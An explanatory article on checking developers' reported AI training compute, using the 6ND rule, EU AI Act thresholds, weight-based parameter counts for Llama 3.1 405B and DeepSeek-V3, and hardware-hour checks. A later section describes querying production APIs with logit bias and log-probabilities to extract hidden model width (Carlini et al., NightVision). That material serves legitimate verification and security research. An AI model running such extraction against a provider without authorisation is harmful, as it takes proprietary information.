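# Checking reported AI training compute against model weights, capabilities and scaling laws

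## What training compute is and what a check can compare it with

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some developers publish this number for their large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 with 25 zeros) to train must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks. Outsiders who want to check a published number rarely see the developer's machines or records, so they must infer the training compute from the model, or at least its answers, and whatever the developer chose to publish about it.

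### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Training the model means adjusting the numbers in this function, which are called parameters or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters.

Tokens are pieces of text (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split it differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, against 3.17 with the previous generation's tokenizer, so the older one would split the same text into about a quarter more tokens. A count of training tokens includes each token every time the model trains on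 it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model whose developer had only 61 billion tokens of text but trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The model's average error in predicting text kept out of training is called the held-out loss, and it falls as training continues. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and many also use reinforcement learning,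 in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Training compute is counted in operations because the count does not depend on the chip. Chips differ widely in speed and price, so an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP on its methods page, *Estimation*, to match the way chip makers state performance. Numbers also come in longer and shorter formats, and a chip typically works twice as fast when the format is half as long. The Commission nevertheless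 counts every operation the same, whatever the format. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in the 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits.

Training compute also appeals to regulators because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples. As the Commission points out, they can therefore set one threshold instead of a separate one for each.

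### The 6ND rule

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token in the forward pass, which runs from input to output. Most of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has one parameter for each pair of input and output, or one million in total. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by its parameter and adds the products, which takes 1,000 multiplications and about 1,000 additions. All 1,000 outputs therefore take about two million operations, or two per parameter.

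Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. At every layer the chip now performs two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One of them carries the error signal back to the layer's inputs, where the layer before can use it; the other turns the signal into a correction for each of the layer's own parameters. Each takes 2N operations, so the backward pass takes 4N and the two passes together 6N. A case that Erben and colleagues discuss bears this out: when a developer freezes some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, since the chip can skip the correction. Multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the total:

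C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule is widely used. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to open models in a table. In that table, a model with 8 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens has the same total compute, 4.8×10^22 FLOP, as a model with 2 billion parameters and four trillion tokens. A compute figure gives only the product of N and D, so an outsider who wants to test the figure has to find both.

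The rule is also an approximation. It leaves out minor operations such as normalisation, and the part of attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones in the same text) whose compute per token grows with the length of the text. Most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06×10^25 from a fuller count. The difference is about 6%, which is smaller than every other source of error in an outside check.

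### Two models with published figures

Few developers publish every input to the formula. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Neither model is near the frontier any longer, but their public figures make them good test cases.

| | Total parameters | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
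| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |

The Llama Team states the same total for Llama, 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives that model's parameter and token counts, and the total is calculated from them.

The two parameter columns differ because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and the model routes each token through only a few of them. Idle experts perform no operations, so only the active parameters count in the formula. Using the total of 671 billion gives 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would rank DeepSeek-V3 above Llama.

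The agreement for Llama perhaps proves very little, since Meta may have arrived at its own figure by the same multiplication. The match shows that three published numbers are consistent with one another. An estimate from the hardware is better evidence because it has different inputs. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Llama's training ran on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the Llama Team measured about 400 trillion FLOP per second on each in that configuration. At that rate, 3.8×10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days, within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for large models.

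DeepSeek's figures pass a similar test. DeepSeek-AI reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Spread over those hours, 3.3×10^24 FLOP is about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, somewhat below what Meta achieved. If the true number of tokens were ten times higher, each chip would have had to run at 3.4 quadrillion FLOP per second, which is beyond the hardware's peak speed. This check constrains the claim only if the chip hours are correct, and those also come from the developer.

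### What the official counts include

Applying the 6ND rule to pretraining does not quite give the number a regulator asks for. The Commission uses two definitions. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model belongs to the more heavily regulated class "with systemic risk", it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes whatever contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whose study is advice and not the Commission's position, instead count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

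| Computation | European Commission, cumulative compute | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | counts | counts |
| Private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) | counts, discarded samples included | left out if other models could reuse it |
| Public synthetic data | left out | left out |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | left out | left out |
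| Training a separate "teacher" model | left out | usually left out |
| Evaluation and safety testing | left out | left out |

The two sets of rules differ on synthetic data. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 practice problems with solutions and keeps the best 10. The Commission would count the compute for all 100, arguing that the developer could not have obtained the 10 without generating the rest. Erben and colleagues would count none of it, because the finished text is a dataset like any other and could be used to train a different model. They concede that the recitals of the AI Act list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, which supports the Commission's position.

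Reinforcement learning is harder to leave out on either view, as one of their examples shows. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned entirely from games against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The choice of rule makes little difference for the two running examples. Pretraining took 95.6% of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours, an extension to longer texts 4.3%, and post-training 0.2%. DeepSeek-AI notes that these hours exclude earlier research and trial runs, which the Commission also leaves out. It also says that it transferred reasoning ability from its DeepSeek-R1 models during post-training. The Commission would count the compute used to generate the R1 outputs unless they were public, but DeepSeek-AI's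 table does not list this compute separately. For Llama, Erben and colleagues guess, based on an assumed batch size, that supervised fine-tuning added about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pretraining. They put the share of post-training in DeepSeek-R1 itself at about 20%, so outsiders cannot assume that the share is small in newer models.

### From evidence to compute

An outsider who knows the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, can calculate compute by multiplication. The outsider can count the parameters layer by layer if the weights are public, but otherwise has to infer their number, for instance from the speed or price of the model's answers. The number of tokens is hard to get in both cases because the weights don't record it, so the outsider must either trust the developer's figure or estimate it.

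An outsider can often measure a model's loss and its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so a check that uses them doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. More compute generally lowers the loss, and a lower loss generally raises the scores, but arithmetic alone doesn't give the size of these effects. Researchers have to train or collect models whose compute they know, fit a curve to the results, and use it to estimate the unknown model's compute.

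The Llama Team used training compute to predict how well its largest model would do before training it. It trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and fitted a straight line relating compute to the probability the models gave to correct benchmark answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions the models got right, adding the older Llama 2 models to reach higher levels of compute. The team combined the two fits and extrapolated across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute to forecast the largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low.

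That result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The small models in the first fit shared the flagship's data and training method, and the team was predicting a score from compute it already knew. A checker has to work backwards through both curves, from the score to the compute. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a large increase in compute barely raises the score, so a point or two of noise in a strong model's score can correspond to a large difference in compute. The checker is also examining a model that someone else trained on their own data. Epoch AI, which uses the method for models whose developers disclose nothing, fits curves to many benchmarks at once and warns that scores become less predictable from compute when models differ in data and training. For the leading models of 2024, it restricted the comparison to reference models at least about as efficient as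 the Llama 3 family.

Such a fit gives capability-equivalent compute, the amount that the reference models needed to reach the same scores. It equals the compute the developer used only if the developer trained exactly as efficiently as the reference models' developers did. If a model scores far better than its declared compute would suggest, the developer may have under-reported or may have found a better way to train. Erben and colleagues therefore propose investigating such outliers further.

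### Factor errors and confidence bands

Estimates of training compute span so many orders of magnitude that an error of 10^24 FLOP would be enormous for one model and trivial for another. Researchers therefore state errors as multiples. If an estimate is accurate to within 3×, the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, errors in the two estimates also multiply. If an outsider's estimate may be off by 2× for parameters and 3× for tokens, the compute estimate could be off by 6× when both errors run in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is nearer 3.7× (the square root of the summed squares of the two factors' logarithms, converted back into a factor).

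Epoch AI assigns each entry in its database to one of three uncertainty bands, of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 orders of magnitude. It treats each band as a 90% confidence interval, so it expects about nine in ten true values to fall inside. The table applies all three bands to the two running examples, assuming that the central figure is right and only the quality of the evidence varies.

| Epoch AI's label | Band | Llama 3.1 405B (FLOP) | DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) |
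|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 1.3×10^25 to 1.1×10^26 | 1.1×10^24 to 9.9×10^24 |
| Likely | ±10× | 3.8×10^24 to 3.8×10^26 | 3.3×10^23 to 3.3×10^25 |
| Speculative | ±31× | 1.2×10^24 to 1.2×10^27 | 1.1×10^23 to 1.0×10^26 |

Llama used 11 to 12 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The ranges for the two models don't overlap if the estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, but they overlap heavily if the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 10. Evidence of that lower precision can therefore fail to distinguish two models whose training compute differs by an order of magnitude.

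An estimate gets the narrowest band when it needs no assumptions, or only mild ones, such as a guess that the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their peak speed. MedBERT, a medical language model, falls in the middle band because its developers stated the chip and the training time but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, falls in the widest band because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. With good disclosure, estimates can be more precise than any of these bands. Across 23 models for which Epoch had both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose having developers report both and taking the geometric mean, which is within 1.2× of each estimate when the two differ by 1.4×, though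 their annex uses the harmonic mean instead. The Commission expects developers to estimate their own compute to within 30%.

Epoch AI also puts a model in the narrowest band when the developer has directly reported its compute, parameters and data, on the view that this leaves little room for error. This convention is sensible for a database, but it doesn't help someone checking whether the developer reported honestly, because the band measures only the uncertainty that remains after accepting the developer's report. An outsider who doesn't accept the report has to estimate the interval again from whatever they can count, measure or fit independently.

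## Counting parameters and operations from released weights

An outsider can count a model's parameters exactly if the developer publishes the weights. The weights are stored in large files as tables of numbers called tensors. In the common safetensors format, each file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor in it, so an outsider can count the parameters without downloading the hundreds of gigabytes that follow. A short configuration file gives the settings that determine the shapes, such as the number of layers and the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). The developer can't understate the count by leaving tensors out, because the model wouldn't run properly without them.

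### Llama 3.1 405B, layer by layer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384 for this model. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Attention needs four tables. The query table turns a token into a description of what to look for, the key table turns each token into something to match against that description, the value table produces the information that a match passes on, and the output table combines the results. The model has 128 parallel heads, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), a study of running Llama models, lists 128 numbers per head, so the query table is 16,384 wide on both sides. The keys and values have only 8 heads, each shared by 16 query heads, so their tables are 1,024 wide on one side.

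The feed-forward part has three tables, and the configuration file sets their inner width at 53,248. The file also gives the exact vocabulary size, 128,256 tokens. One table turns tokens into lists of numbers (the embeddings), and another turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

| Component | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query table | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268,435,456 |
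| Key table | 16,384 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Value table | 16,384 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Attention output table | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268,435,456 |
| Three feed-forward tables | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617,245,696 |
| Normalisation | 2 × 16,384 | 32,768 |
| **One layer** | | **3,187,703,808** |
| 126 layers | | 401,650,679,808 |
| Embeddings | 128,256 × 16,384 | 2,101,346,304 |
| Output layer | 128,256 × 16,384 | 2,101,346,304 |
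| Final normalisation | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| **Whole model** | | **405,853,388,800** |

The total is 405.9 billion parameters, which Meta rounds down in the model's name. Assuming that every attention head had its own keys and values would give 469 billion, 16% too many.

The embeddings add parameters but almost no compute, because the model only looks up one row for each token. Epoch AI therefore assigns them no operations. The other 403.8 billion parameters take part in the multiplications, and at six operations each they require 2,422 billion FLOP per training token.

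### Total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V3

Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, did the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Attention takes 187 million parameters per layer. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward part of 396 million parameters, and the other 58 have experts instead. Each expert has three 7,168 by 2,048 tables, or 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in a layer have 11.3 billion. Adding the embeddings, the output layer and the small tables that route tokens to experts brings the total to 671 billion.

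One of the 257 experts processes every token, and the model picks 8 of the other 256 for each token. A token uses 9 experts, or 396 million parameters, which is exactly the size of the ordinary feed-forward part in the first three layers. Each layer has about 583 million active parameters, including attention, and the 61 layers together have 35.6 billion. The routing tables add 0.1 billion and the output layer 0.9 billion, for a total of 36.6 billion, which rounds to DeepSeek-AI's figure of 37 billion.

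The 18-fold error from using total parameters comes almost entirely from the experts. Each token uses 9 of 257 experts, or about one in 29, but it uses the attention tables in full, which lowers the overall ratio to 18. The error is larger for newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, a ratio of 33. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active, a ratio of 22.

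The tensor shapes show how many experts a model has but not how many each token uses. The configuration file gives that number, and an outsider can test it by running the model, since a wrong setting should make its predictions worse. The compute estimate also depends on training having used the same number. Some training software drops tokens when an expert is overloaded, which would lower the true compute, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that V3 dropped no tokens during training.

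### Operations that the parameter count misses

The 6ND rule leaves out the step in which attention compares each token with the earlier ones. By Epoch AI's formula, this step takes 2 × H × L × (K + V) operations per token in a forward pass through one layer, where H is the number of heads, L the length of the text, and K and V the sizes of each head's keys and values. Training triples this figure. Restricting attention to earlier tokens, which make up half the text on average, then halves it.

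For Llama, the result is 101 billion FLOP per token on texts of 8,192 tokens and 1,620 billion on texts of 131,072. On the longer texts, this adds two-thirds to the compute of the ordinary multiplications. About 5% of Llama's training tokens were in the longer texts, so the average is 178 billion. Adding the 2,422 billion above and multiplying by 15.6 trillion tokens gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP, the same as the fuller count by Erben and colleagues.

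For DeepSeek-V3, which pretrained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, attention adds 31 billion FLOP per token to the 220 billion from its active parameters. The total of about 250 billion agrees with the figure in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the hardware behind the model. Attention adds much more in the stage after pretraining, when DeepSeek-AI extended the model to texts of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes imply that this stage processed about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total, yet it took 4.3% of the chip hours. By the same formula, each of these tokens took on average 3.3 times as many FLOP as a pretraining token. This accounts for only part of the extra chip time, which suggests that the chips also ran less efficiently on long texts.

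The formula assumes that each token attends to all the earlier text, which V4-Flash doesn't do. Some of its layers select only 512 entries from a compressed record of the text, and others compress the text 128-fold. An outsider has to work out the operation count from the model's description or code.

DeepSeek-V3 also has a module that learns to predict the token after next and can be discarded after training. The module holds about 11.6 billion parameters that are not included in the model's 671 billion. It raises the compute per token by only about 4%, because the only parts that add compute are its active experts, its attention and a second use of the output layer. If a developer trained with such a module and removed it before release, the shapes of the remaining weights would not reveal it.

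A checker who infers the parameter count from file size needs to know the number format, which changes the size of the file but not the number of parameters or operations. DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and half as much at 8 bits. Some releases also pack two 4-bit numbers into one byte, so the shapes in the file headers can show too few entries, and the checker has to read the format along with the shape.

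Pruning and merging cause larger errors. Pruning deletes some of a model's parameters, so if a developer removes half of them after training, applying 6ND to the rest gives half the true compute. Merging averages the parameters of several models of the same shape, and the result looks like one model. If the developer pretrained those models separately, the count misses all but one of the pretraining runs. If they were all fine-tuned from one base model, it misses only the extra fine-tuning. Epoch AI's rule is to include the training compute of any base model used as a component, but an outsider can apply it only if they know the component existed.

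### Testing DeepSeek-V3's chip hours

The 6ND rule gave a speed of about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each of DeepSeek's chips. The exact operation count gives a more precise estimate, and dividing that by the chip's peak speed gives its utilisation, or share of peak, which outsiders can compare with other training runs. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 38.94% of the peak in 16-bit format, which implies a peak of about 989 trillion. The speeds in the table are the operations for 14.8 trillion tokens divided by chip time, using either the 2.664 million chip hours for pretraining or the 2.788 million for all stages.

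| Operations per token | Hours | Implied speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (6 × 37 billion) | 2.788 million | 327 | 33% |
| 222 billion (6 × 37 billion) | 2.664 million | 343 | 35% |
| 250 billion (with attention) | 2.664 million | 386 | 39% |
| 281 billion (attention without the halving) | 2.664 million | 434 | 44% |

The simplest version of the test gives about a third. It spreads the pretraining operations over the hours of all stages, so it slightly understates the speed. The third row is the best estimate. Software that computes attention in full and then discards the half it doesn't need would perform the operations in the last row, and some developers report utilisation on that basis. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same convention for both.

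A utilisation of 39% is plausible. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs, and Meta reports 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip for Llama, which is 40% utilisation on H100 chips with the same 16-bit peak. Utilisation can also be lower. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller open model, gives 5.7×10^22 FLOP over roughly 250,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's older A100. That is 63 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or about 20% of the A100's 16-bit peak.

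If DeepSeek's chips achieved between 30 and 50% of peak throughput, the stated hours are enough to process 11 to 19 trillion tokens. The claimed 14.8 trillion is near the middle of that range, and the test can't detect an understatement of 20%.

The 8-bit format weakens the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3's training did most of its multiplications in 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so 386 trillion FLOP per second is only about a fifth of the 8-bit peak. At half that peak, the same chips could have processed 38 trillion tokens in the same hours. This seems unlikely, since DeepSeek-AI kept attention in higher precision and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. But an outsider who relies on the 16-bit peak would wrongly conclude that 38 trillion tokens was physically impossible.

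Zhao and colleagues also published a measured rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip hours, almost exactly the reported figure. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's published numbers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't independently show that they are true. Even the 385 trillion FLOP per second comes from multiplying the token rate per chip by the 250 billion operations per token. If a developer had halved both the tokens and the hours in its report, the implied utilisation would be unchanged. Detecting this would take outside evidence about the hours, for example from a cloud company that rented out the chips. Erben and colleagues note that such providers might be able to verify usage without seeing proprietary information.

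### What the weights do not record

Training changes the values of a model's parameters but not the shapes of its weight tensors. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B filled with random numbers has the same 405,853,388,800 parameters as the finished model, so the parameter count cannot be used to determine how many tokens the model processed or how often it processed the same text. Researchers have looked for traces of the token count in the parameter values, but this gives only estimates.

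Weights also don't show abandoned runs and experiments. Before training V3, DeepSeek-AI tested its 8-bit method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The larger one was similar in size to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 155 billion FLOP per token according to Zhao and colleagues. At that rate, one such run would take about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's pretraining. The official counts leave out such experiments anyway. Omitting a larger parent model, whose outputs or parameters the developer used to make the released one, is more serious.

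The token count therefore has to come from the developer, and most developers who publish weights and a technical report do give one. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Of the 27 releases that were open-weight but not fully open-source, 23 met the criterion for data size. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, although some others gave chip hours or compute budgets without enough detail to meet it. The sample favours well-documented models, because inclusion normally required a technical report. DeepSeek's score fell from 5 for V3 to 3 for V4-Flash, so outsiders have less to check in the newer model even though its weights are public.

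The weights still make it possible to calculate how many training tokens would use a given amount of compute. By the 6ND rule, each trillion tokens takes 2.9×10^23 FLOP for V4-Pro and 7.8×10^22 for V4-Flash. V4-Pro would reach the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, 2.3 times as many as V3's pretraining used, and V4-Flash after 128 trillion.

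## Estimating a closed model's size from its API outputs, speed and price

Developers that keep a model's weights private usually still sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get answers back. Some APIs also return the probability of each token, which can reveal the model's width, sometimes exactly. Customers can always measure an API's speed and price, but these give much rougher estimates of the number of parameters because they also depend on the provider's chips, software and profit margin.

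### Recovering the width from output scores

The output layer is the table that turns a model's final list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension. In Llama 3.1 405B, the output layer turns 16,384 numbers into 128,256 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

A few numbers determine many scores, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5 tokens. Its output table has two columns of five numbers, and every list of scores is a multiple of the first column plus a multiple of the second. Once an outsider has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a combination of those two. The outsider can find the width by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a combination of the earlier ones.

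In general, let W be the output table, with one row per token and h columns, where h is the width. Let H hold the model's internal lists for n different prompts, one list per column. The scores for all the prompts then form the matrix

Q = W × H

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Every column of Q is a mixture of the h columns of W, so the rank of Q is at most h. With more than h varied prompts, the rank equals h unless the model doesn't use all its dimensions.

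Chips round their results, and the rounding errors add tiny variations in every direction, so the measured matrix almost always has a higher rank than the model's width, h. Researchers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the scores vary in each independent direction, and sort them from largest to smallest. The values drop sharply where real variation ends and rounding noise begins, and the number of values before the drop gives the width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models and came within one of the true width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and found that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

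Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores, but in early 2024 OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues gave four tokens at a time a bonus large enough to put them in the top five with the token that was already most likely. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so subtracting the bonus from that difference gave each token's original score relative to the most likely token. Repeating this for other tokens and prompts filled in the matrix.

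With OpenAI's permission, the researchers applied the method to five of its models. They measured a width of 1,024 for the older model ada and 2,048 for babbage, also an older model, at a cost of about $1 and $2 in queries. A later model, babbage-002, had a width of 1,536. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used commercial model, cost about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right, which is unusually strong evidence for an outside check. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

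Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In nearly 6,000 outputs, they saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would raise the measured rank. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, an online commentary on the paper, gives about even odds to 4,608 instead. This is 9 × 512, which would suit Nvidia's A100 chip because the chip's 108 processing units divide evenly by 9. It also falls inside the measured range, so it doesn't require faulty outputs to explain the measurement. Parameters in a layer grow with the square of the width, so 4,608 would give 27% more per layer than 4,096.

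### From width to parameters

An outsider who knows a model's width also needs the number of layers to estimate its parameter count. A rough rule is 12 × layers × width². For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, this gives 406 billion, almost exactly right. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, it gives 38 billion, close to the 37 billion active parameters and far below the total of 671 billion. The rule gives the active count because the experts that process one token are together about the size of an ordinary feed-forward part, and the idle experts don't affect the width.

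Finlayson and colleagues used a version of this reasoning for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought it probably had a similar number of active parameters. They warned that the total could be much higher if it is a mixture-of-experts model. The estimate assumes that OpenAI made similar design choices to other developers, and it would be wrong if the model had unusually many layers.

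### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the method before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. A provider can stop it by refusing the score bonus, but customers also use the bonus for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model from using certain words. Hiding the log-probabilities is less effective, because a customer can still raise a token's bonus until the model outputs it and work out the score from the bonus required, although this takes many more queries.

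A provider could also fake the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding extra columns to its output table and feeding them random noise, scaled so that the predictions barely changed. This trick makes a model look larger, so it wouldn't help a developer under-report its training compute.

### NightVision

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial APIs now return at most the log-probability of the token the model chose, and don't let users add a bonus to a token's score. Their method, NightVision, published in July 2026, works under these restrictions. It estimates the model's width from single log-probabilities, then uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

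The method needs log-probabilities for the same set of tokens under many prompts, but each call returns only one token, which the model picks at random. NightVision therefore uses prompts whose next token is hard to predict, each made of five characters drawn from scripts and symbols such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. It also sets the temperature to 2, the highest that most APIs allow, to spread the model's choices more evenly across tokens. It sends each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times, then drops the prompts and tokens with the most missing values until the remaining table is complete.

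The table must have more rows and more columns than the model's width, or its rank can't reach that width. Even with a large enough table, the singular values fall gradually, so the software estimates the width from a bend in their curve and rounds up to a multiple of 128.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The width estimates were off by 23% on average, and by 9% on the mixture-of-experts models. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%. The largest errors, 49 to 64%, were on ordinary models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table was too small to show the full variation even at the largest budget, so the result was only a lower bound.

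To estimate the number of layers, NightVision sends very long prompts, asks for very short answers and measures how long each answer takes. On a long prompt, the model spends most of its time comparing each token with the earlier ones, and the response time follows roughly

time ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, d the width, and α a fixed delay. The researchers find β and α from models whose design they know, insert the estimated width, and solve for L. They then calculate the parameters with a formula much like the rule above, assuming a design similar to Llama's.

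When the researchers gave NightVision the correct width, its estimates of layer and parameter counts were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The parameter estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was off by only 14%, but errors often exceeded 100% for models below 3 billion parameters. When NightVision also had to estimate the width, its average errors on a set of models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were about 40% for width, 25% for layer count and 65% for parameter count.

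An error in the width estimate also affects the estimates of layers and parameters. The timing formula gives the product of layers and width, so if the width estimate is 40% too low, the layer estimate will be 67% too high, even with perfect timing. Parameters grow with layers times width squared, so the parameter estimate will be about 40% too low. A developer's correct compute figure could therefore look too high.

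NightVision is also expensive. It needs more than 2×10^11 tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens, and few frontier models are priced that low. Reaching a 30% error on the width took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues needed. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B, and a wider model needs a larger table.

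The timing stage has not yet been tested under commercial conditions either. Ellis and colleagues list mixture-of-experts deployments and varied serving setups as untested. Artificial Analysis, which measures the performance of commercial APIs, lists times to first token for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that range from 0.88 seconds on Google's cloud to 1.67 seconds on Microsoft's. Some of this difference may be fixed delay, which the constant α would cover, but different chips would also change β. NightVision can correct for a change in β only if the outsider can time other models of known design on the same service.

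### Estimating size from generation speed

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters it needs from its memory. The speed of this reading, called memory bandwidth, limits how fast one user can receive tokens:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

For example, Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. The chip must read all of them to produce each token, which takes 21 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 47 tokens per second for a user. Conversely, an outsider who sees one H100 produce 47 tokens per second for a user, and knows that the parameters take one byte each, can conclude that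 the model has at most 70 billion active parameters.

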